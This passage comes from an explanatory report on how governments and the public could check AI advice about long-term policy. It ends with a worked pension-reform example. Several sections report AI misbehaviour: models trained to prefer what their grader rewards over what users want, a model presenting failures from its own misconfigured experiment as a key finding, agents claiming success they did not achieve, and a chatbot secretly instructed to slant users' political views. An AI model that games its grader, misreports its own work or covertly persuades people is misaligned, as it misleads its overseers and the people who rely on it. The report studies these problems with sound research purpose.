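The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims alone explained 75%. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think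 their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

A reader impressed by a forecast with 212 sources could be making the same mistake. The sources may well be good, but the study suggests that a long list of claims is persuasive whether or not the claims are sound. But the persuaders in the study were trying to change people's minds, and the listeners had no reason to check anything during a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. A government analyst who has a week and a library to check the sources should do better.

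Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading offers little protection to a minister who signs a law within days of reading a report.

Debate might help because each side can expose the other's false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one persuader at a time, similar to the single adviser in the debate experiments. But if judges respond to the number of claims, the debater who makes more could still win.

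### Training a model to please its grader

An AI system may learn to give answers that win approval even if nobody tells it to persuade anyone. Developers often train models by having people or other models grade their answers, then reinforcing those that get high grades. This can make the answers better, or just more appealing to the grader.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) tried to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later versions more often chose the behavior favored by the grader.

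For most tasks, developers can limit the damage by improving the grader, because somebody will notice if it approves programs that look good but don't run. But nobody will find out in time that a grader was wrong about a forecast for 2075. If graders prefer thorough explanations that end with a confident number, a model could learn to write them even when the honest answer is that nobody knows.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate as a remedy, with an AI judge whose verdicts tended to become less reliable during training. The judge saw one side's argument alone, the argument and a reply, or the argument, a reply and a rebuttal. When the researchers weakened the judge so that it couldn't solve the problems itself, its verdicts stayed most reliable with all three turns and least reliable with one. The model trained by the weak judge with the rebuttal was almost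 as accurate as one trained by the normal judge without it. In preliminary tests, the rebuttal didn't help the normal judge.

This seems to conflict with the finding that debate often doesn't help weak AI judges, possibly because the studies measured different things. Debate may make a judge harder to fool over thousands of rounds of training even if it doesn't make the judge's verdict on a single question more accurate. In both studies, researchers could compare the verdicts with correct answers, but developers who trained a model on questions about 2075 would have no correct answers yet, so they couldn't tell whether the judge's verdicts were getting worse.

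### How AI does on open-ended research

Even an AI system that isn't sycophantic may miss problems in its own work. The research group Epoch AI has tested this on tasks from its own work, and its staff grade the results by hand, using the standards they apply to each other. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

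In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

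GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only that conclusion, with its precise percentage, would have had no reason to suspect that the experiment was set up badly.

In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

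That preference is a problem for any plan to have AI systems review one another's forecasts. Gathering evidence about a pension reform is largely work they do well, but somebody also has to decide which evidence matters most and whether the first draft missed something. A system that favours its own work may approve an answer because it would have written the same one.

Epoch AI's tasks are not about the future of society, and a small organisation's standards may be unusual, but other tests found a similar weakness. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

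In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the work of AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. If this carries over to policy advice, a reviewer who checks only the methods could approve a careful answer to the wrong question. For example, an AI system might estimate precisely how a higher pension age would affect public debt, when the more important question is whether people in their seventies could find work.

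### What written reasons are good for

Reasons are useful even to a reader who can't tell whether they are sound. Suppose three analysts each start from 50% and arrive at a 70% chance that a government will fall. Each has multiplied the odds by 7/3. If they relied on independent evidence, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If they all relied on the same report, the combined probability is still 70%. A reader needs the analysts' sources as well as their probabilities to tell which case applies.

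Reasons also make a forecast easier to update. If a nasal spray passes its final trial in 2031, anyone who knows how FutureSearch arrived at 7% can replace the relevant number instead of starting again, as they would have to if they had only the 7%.

Some evidence suggests that the reasons people give also indicate how well they forecast. Karvetski and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used software to analyse written explanations from forecasting tournaments. The best forecasters referred more often to comparable past cases and did more to weigh and combine opposing views. Training and teamwork, which made people more accurate, also made their explanations more like those of the best forecasters.

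These findings come from questions that resolved fairly soon, and they probably apply less to AI systems than to people. A person who mentions a base rate has usually thought to look for one, but a language model can add a base rate and a paragraph of objections to any answer, including a bad one. If developers rewarded models for these features, the features would soon stop distinguishing good forecasts from bad ones.

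The stated reasons may not be the real ones either. Kimi-K2, for example, gave a sensible explanation for an interest rate that it may have memorized. Users can test for this by changing one of the stated reasons and asking again in a new conversation. If they told FutureSearch's system that a preventative had already passed its final trial, its 7% estimate should rise considerably. If it didn't, the history of failed vaccines probably wasn't what kept the estimate low.

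### Human experts are hard to check too

Most of these difficulties also apply to people. Economists, columnists and think tanks give advice about the coming decades without a record of accurate long-range forecasts, and their readers judge them by their arguments and reputation. To be consistent, anyone who rejects an AI system's advice because nobody can verify it should be just as suspicious of theirs. The relevant comparison is between the AI and the people the user would otherwise have believed.

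AI systems are also easier to test than human experts in some ways. Researchers can ask a system the same question 500 times, mention in half the conversations that the user owns shares in a drug company, and check whether the forecasts differ between the two groups. They can also plant a false statistic in the system's sources and count how often it detects the error. A human expert would recognize these tests by the second attempt, and many prominent experts would refuse to take part.

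This is a good argument for testing AI systems more thoroughly than anyone tests people, but it doesn't show that AI systems reason about the long term as well as people do. Human experts have spent years watching particular institutions, and some of what they know has never been written down. They also disagree in public, so a reader who follows several of them will usually hear an objection to a bad argument. If millions of people ask a single AI system the same question, they may all get an answer with the same flaw.

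## AI as an adviser to governments and the public

Governments have long taken long-term advice from people whose accuracy nobody could check in time. Several proposals would have AI systems regularly work alongside those advisers or replace them. The proposals differ mostly in how they try to make the advice trustworthy.

### An adviser that political rivals can trust

The most ambitious proposal is to use reliable AI to make facts harder to distort in politics and journalism. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, described it in a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He argues that many political disputes are about facts that people distort because the truth is inconvenient. For example, the evidence might support a probability of 70%, while one side behaves as if it were 100% and the other as if it were 0%. Shulman argues that politicians would find the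 70% figure hard to ignore if everyone knew it came from a demonstrably reliable AI system. Few journalists invent sources, because others can easily expose them, but many mislead readers by choosing which true facts to report. Shulman hopes that AI could make a misleading selection as easy to expose as an invented source.

Shulman's main example is COVID. He argues that AI advisers would have told officials in Wuhan to report the outbreak, warned American leaders that blocking other laboratories' tests was crippling contact tracing, and shown the president what was holding up vaccine trials. Politicians who paid for vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked could have cited the advice if the vaccines failed, and those who ignored it would have looked worse. He thinks the political effect could be enormous even if only 5% of voters took such advice seriously and changed their votes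 because of it.

Most of this advice is about the next few weeks or months, so an AI system could build up a record on similar questions. But how much to spend on preventing the next pandemic is a long-horizon question. Shulman puts the damage from COVID at more than $10 trillion and thinks that $100 billion a year on prevention would be worth it. If the damage is $10 trillion, the spending pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly probability of such a pandemic by at least one percentage point. Prevention would have to halve a yearly probability of 2%, and if the probability is 0.5%, even perfect prevention wouldn't be worth the money. A finance minister couldn't use an AI system's good record on contact tracing to decide which of these probabilities to believe.

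Shulman's answer to the checking problem has several parts:

1. Each political party or country trains its own AI system to predict events accurately, or adapts an existing one.
2. Its experts examine the inside of the system to find out what the system itself treats as true, as opposed to what it tells people.
3. The rivals compare results. If their systems agree, people who can't inspect any of them have a reason to believe the answer, just as it is reassuring that scientists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived.
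4. For questions without known answers, researchers find rules of reasoning that improve accuracy on questions with known answers, and apply the same rules.

The rules should be few and simple, so that nobody can tailor them to produce a particular answer. Researchers would also train an AI system to deceive them while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until the system could no longer do so. One rule Shulman gives as an example is to announce a hypothesis before collecting the data. Only about half the studies in prestigious journals may hold up when others repeat them, but studies that a journal accepted before the results were known seem to hold up about as often as they should.

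Agreement between rivals' systems would be good evidence that neither side had rigged its own, but weaker evidence that the answer is right, because systems trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. Scientists' agreement about dinosaurs rests on physical evidence, which doesn't yet exist for 2050. The tested rules are more promising, but researchers would still need to show that rules which work over a few months also work over decades. Shulman suggests testing them on the past, for example by checking whether a model using them could have predicted quantum mechanics from what people knew in 1900. The model would have to be trained only on text from before then, and existing models of this kind are so weak that a failure would be little evidence against the rules.

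### Systems that only answer questions

Some proposals try to make the adviser safe by limiting what it can do. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examine an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and conclude that even this design presents considerable challenges. An answer can have large effects if a government acts on it, so a system with its own goals could pursue them through its advice.

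The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want an AI adviser with no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains why they distrust systems trained to maximise a reward. A system told to reduce deadly diseases, for example, could do so by eliminating all life. A forecaster rewarded for being right might have a reason to make its forecasts come true. Their proposed alternative, "Scientist AI", would develop theories to explain observations and use those theories to give probabilities, without trying to influence events.

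A system without goals has no motive to mislead a minister about pensions in 2060, but its forecast can still be wrong, and the outcome needed to check it is still missing. The system might help with checking indirectly by considering several theories and reporting which ones lead to a high forecast and which to a low one. The minister would still have to decide how much to trust each theory.

### Public forecasts, assemblies and mediators

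AI systems could also publish forecasts on important questions, together with all the research behind them. Readers could trace each claim to its source and see where the system had looked for contrary evidence and found none. Grants would pay for the work, so that nobody would have a commercial reason to favour an answer. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has argued for developing AI tools for reasoning and coordination early, so that people have them when they make decisions about more dangerous AI.

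Publishing a forecast lets critics find mistakes that a private client would miss. It would make assumptions easy to find, such as that AI won't transform drug development, though it can't show whether they are true. But a widely read forecast is more likely to change the outcome it predicts.

In *Machine Advisors*, the philosopher Petr Špecián (2024) proposes that language models replace the human experts who advise elected assemblies. Members would consult the models, then debate and vote. Experts are scarce, often specialise narrowly and worry about their careers, whereas every member could question a model for as long as necessary. Špecián expects debate to catch many of the models' mistakes. He expects most of the rest to be random, affecting different members in different ways, so that they largely cancel out in the vote.

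The effect of AI advice on an assembly's accuracy depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose 301 members vote on a factual question, and each has a 55% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 96% of the time. If they all follow the same AI system, the majority is right only as often as the system is, so a system that is right 80% of the time would lower the assembly's accuracy from 96% to 80%. The loss would be smaller in a real assembly, where members' errors are far from independent because parties vote together and share experts. But an assembly that relied on two or three popular models could become less accurate even if each member were better informed than before.

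Špecián suggests consulting several models, because he expects them to agree on accurate information and disagree on errors. This is too optimistic, because language models often give the same wrong answer. His other suggestion, having models write dissenting opinions, doesn't require their errors to be independent. A model can argue that AI will speed up drug development even if it gives this a low probability, and the members can then ask why the main forecast assumed otherwise.

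Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, helps small groups agree on a statement of their opinions. Each member writes a view on a political question. A language model drafts several joint statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The group then sees the statement predicted to win, criticises it and gets a revised version. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

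Researchers can check this kind of work immediately by asking people whether they endorse the statement. That makes it suitable for questions of value, such as how to share the cost of pensions between generations. But the machine doesn't check facts, so a group could unanimously endorse a statement based on a bad forecast.

### What governments have done so far

Politicians already consult chatbots. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. *New Scientist* obtained the conversations under freedom of information law and published them in March 2025. That August the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used AI services for a second opinion.

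The British government has tested another use of AI more carefully. Its Consult tool sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In a 2025 trial on a Scottish consultation, officials compared the tool's results with how human experts sorted the same responses. They could make this comparison because people can do the task themselves. Nobody seems to have published a similar record of a government's AI forecasts, graded later.

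Kyle's conversations were saved, but that isn't enough to make the advice checkable, because an explanation of why businesses are slow to adopt AI can't be scored. If he had also asked how likely it was that half of businesses would be using AI by the end of 2027, his successor could check the answer a year from now.

### Errors in answers that anyone could check

During the 2026 American midterm campaign, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. The researchers used questions based on popular Google searches, and by late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The nonprofit's founder, Page Gardner (2026), reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers on how to vote contained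 wrong or outdated information. In 5.9% of the answers, the mistake could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on Claude's website. In Spanish, 32% of the voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

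The Washington Post found similar problems when it asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every American county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. The chatbots often relied on websites with false information that itself seemed to be AI-generated.

Long-horizon advice depends partly on current facts, so these errors matter even though questions with official answers don't measure how well AI forecasts the distant future. A system could get a registration deadline wrong and still reason well about pensions. Across all the questions in Gardner's test, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error. If a policy report combined ten such answers and the errors were independent, it would have about a 41% chance of containing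 at least one. Officials can find these errors, and should do so before they debate long-term forecasts.

### Advice with a hidden slant

An adviser can also mislead without stating anything false. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far a chatbot can secretly change its users' opinions. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this only when the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

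The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts corresponded to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could easily have been due to chance.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the slanted version had encountered it. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everybody's home page, but 40% still never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it usually did so in passing, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even so, participants with the slanted version were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

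This is reassuring about everyday chatbot use, but much less so about policy advice, because someone who asks an AI system about basic income has already raised the subject and wants a long answer. In a smaller experiment from the same study, closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Officials might be harder to influence than ordinary voters, since they know more about the subject and can consult colleagues, but the study didn't test them.

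Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect a hidden slant, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Auditors could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* suggests independent audits of voting advice, overseen by a politically independent agency, though it notes that countries such as Canada don't have a suitable one. Auditing is also difficult because answers can vary by user. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that researchers studying this think it is too early for firm conclusions about chatbots' bias.

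Long-horizon forecasts are harder to audit than voting advice. If a system gives a 60% chance that a tax on data centres will slow economic growth by 2045, nobody knows what forecast an unbiased system would have given. Repeating the question over time reveals a bias that somebody adds later, but not one present since training. Auditors could instead vary whose interests are at stake. For example, they could ask about the same tax on AI companies and on steelmakers, and check whether any difference between the forecasts has a good economic explanation.

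### Who controls the adviser, and who still does the thinking

Shulman recognises that companies have an interest in some of the advice their systems give. If ChatGPT recommends rules that suit OpenAI, a regulator has good reason to be suspicious. Governments are no safer as owners of these systems. Shulman imagines a ruling party that uses AI to make its officials as loyal as possible, and ends up with leaders who believe the party's own propaganda. Many voters might also choose an adviser that confirms what they already think, as many newspaper readers do.

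Shulman's remedy is to have rival parties inspect the systems, just as both main American parties are represented on the Federal Election Commission. This could work where the parties are roughly equal in power and each can afford its own experts. It offers little protection in a one-party state, or against a bias that all the parties share. Shulman expects AI to make things either much better or much worse, and his best guess is that it will greatly improve public understanding overall.

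In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) worries that even if AI forecasts are honest and accurate, experts and decision-makers who are given a finished probability will no longer think through possible futures together. He cites research by Tetlock and others which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. Officials who stopped making their own forecasts would also become worse at noticing when the AI's forecasts were absurd.

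Ministers can safely rely on actuaries, even though few ministers can check their calculations, because actuaries get regular feedback from the number of people who die each year. An adviser forecasting the state of society in 2060 gets almost no feedback. Officials can keep some of their own judgement by writing down a forecast before they see the AI's, which takes perhaps an hour.

### A pension reform, step by step

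Suppose a government is considering raising the pension age from 67 to 70 by 2045. All figures in this example are invented. The aim is to use AI advice without trusting an answer about 2045 that nobody can check.

The ministry first separates factual questions, such as how many people in their late sixties will find work, from questions of value, such as how much hardship for bricklayers is acceptable in return for lower taxes on the young. The questions of value are for parliament to decide. Some calculations also depend on value judgements that are easy to miss. A saving of €10 billion in 2060 is worth about €7.1 billion today if the ministry discounts the future at 1% a year, but only €2.6 billion at 4%. The choice of rate depends partly on how much people today should care about people in 2060. If the ministry doesn't specify a rate, the AI system will choose one and may mention it only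 in a footnote. It is safer to ask for the effects in each year and discount them separately.

Next, the ministry looks for questions whose answers will be known soon and are relevant to the long-term result. Officials record their own probabilities, then ask several AI systems the same questions in separate conversations. The officials specify that the pension age will rise by six months in 2028, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a forecast took the reform into account.

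| By the end of 2029 | Officials | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will more than 65% of people aged 60–66 have a job? | 50% | 62% | 58% |
| Will new disability claims in this age group have risen by more than 10%? | 30% | 22% | 41% |
| Will parliament have voted to stop further increases? | 15% | 8% | 12% |

The disagreement about disability claims is probably the most useful part of the table. The answers might differ because System B predicts that people who can't retire will claim disability benefits instead, while System A's answer is based on stricter rules for these benefits. The ministry can check whether stricter rules are planned, and may find that it has to decide on the rules itself. The agreement about employment is less informative, because both answers may be based on the same optimistic report. One of the systems should therefore also write the best case against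 the reform.

A ministry should save each question it asks an AI, the answer, the date and the model version, along with the sources and main assumptions. Without the model version, nobody could tell later whether a new answer reflected new evidence or a new model. The ministry should also publish the log, or give it to an auditor, so that a future minister can't delete inaccurate forecasts unnoticed.

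Then it looks for a version of the reform that can be stopped partway. Suppose the full reform is worth €100 billion if most of the people affected can find work, and costs €80 billion if they can't. If p is the probability that they can find work, passing the whole reform now, in a form that is hard to reverse, is worth 100p − 80(1 − p) billion euros on average. The alternative is to raise the age by six months and continue only after a review in 2030. The delay reduces the gain to €85 billion, but stopping early limits the loss to €15 billion. At p = 60%, the full reform is worth €28 billion on average and the gradual one €45 billion.

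The full reform is better than the gradual one only if p is above about 81%. If one system's estimate of p is 55% and another's is 75%, the ministry doesn't need to know which is right, because the gradual reform is better either way. A reversible first step can therefore make the decision depend much less on how accurate the long-horizon forecast is.

The gradual version works only if reviewers can recognise failure and the government acts on it. If there is a 50% chance that a failing reform continues anyway and costs the full €80 billion, the gradual version is worth only €32 billion at p = 60%, and the full reform becomes better once p is above 68%. Some decisions also can't wait. A country about to lose access to credit may need the whole reform at once, and a gradual response to a new pandemic can be worse than none.

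In 2030 the ministry scores the forecasts. If disability claims have risen by 14%, System B's probability of 41% gets a Brier score of 0.35 on that question, and System A's 22% gets 0.61. It can take hundreds of questions to show which system forecasts better, so three are far too few. The outcomes are more useful as evidence about the reform, especially if the law already states which outcomes would stop the next increase. If ministers set that limit after seeing the results, they will be tempted to put it just beyond the actual figure.

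Researchers have tested some of these steps separately. AI systems can forecast well over a few months, but nobody has shown that they can forecast the effects of a pension reform three years ahead. Combining several forecasts often improves accuracy, though it doesn't remove a bias they all share. The evidence for writing down predictions in advance comes from scientific journals, where researchers have different reasons to hide failures than ministers do. The advantage of the gradual reform follows from the arithmetic, but only if the invented figures are roughly realistic.

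Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. Špecián suggests experiments in which human experts and AI systems advise simulated assemblies. These could show whether members understand the advice and whether it improves their forecasts. A government could also test the procedure on real decisions that many towns make at about the same time, such as whether to merge schools as the number of children falls. It could randomly assign half the towns to follow the procedure and, five years later, compare how quickly each group changed the plans that weren't working.
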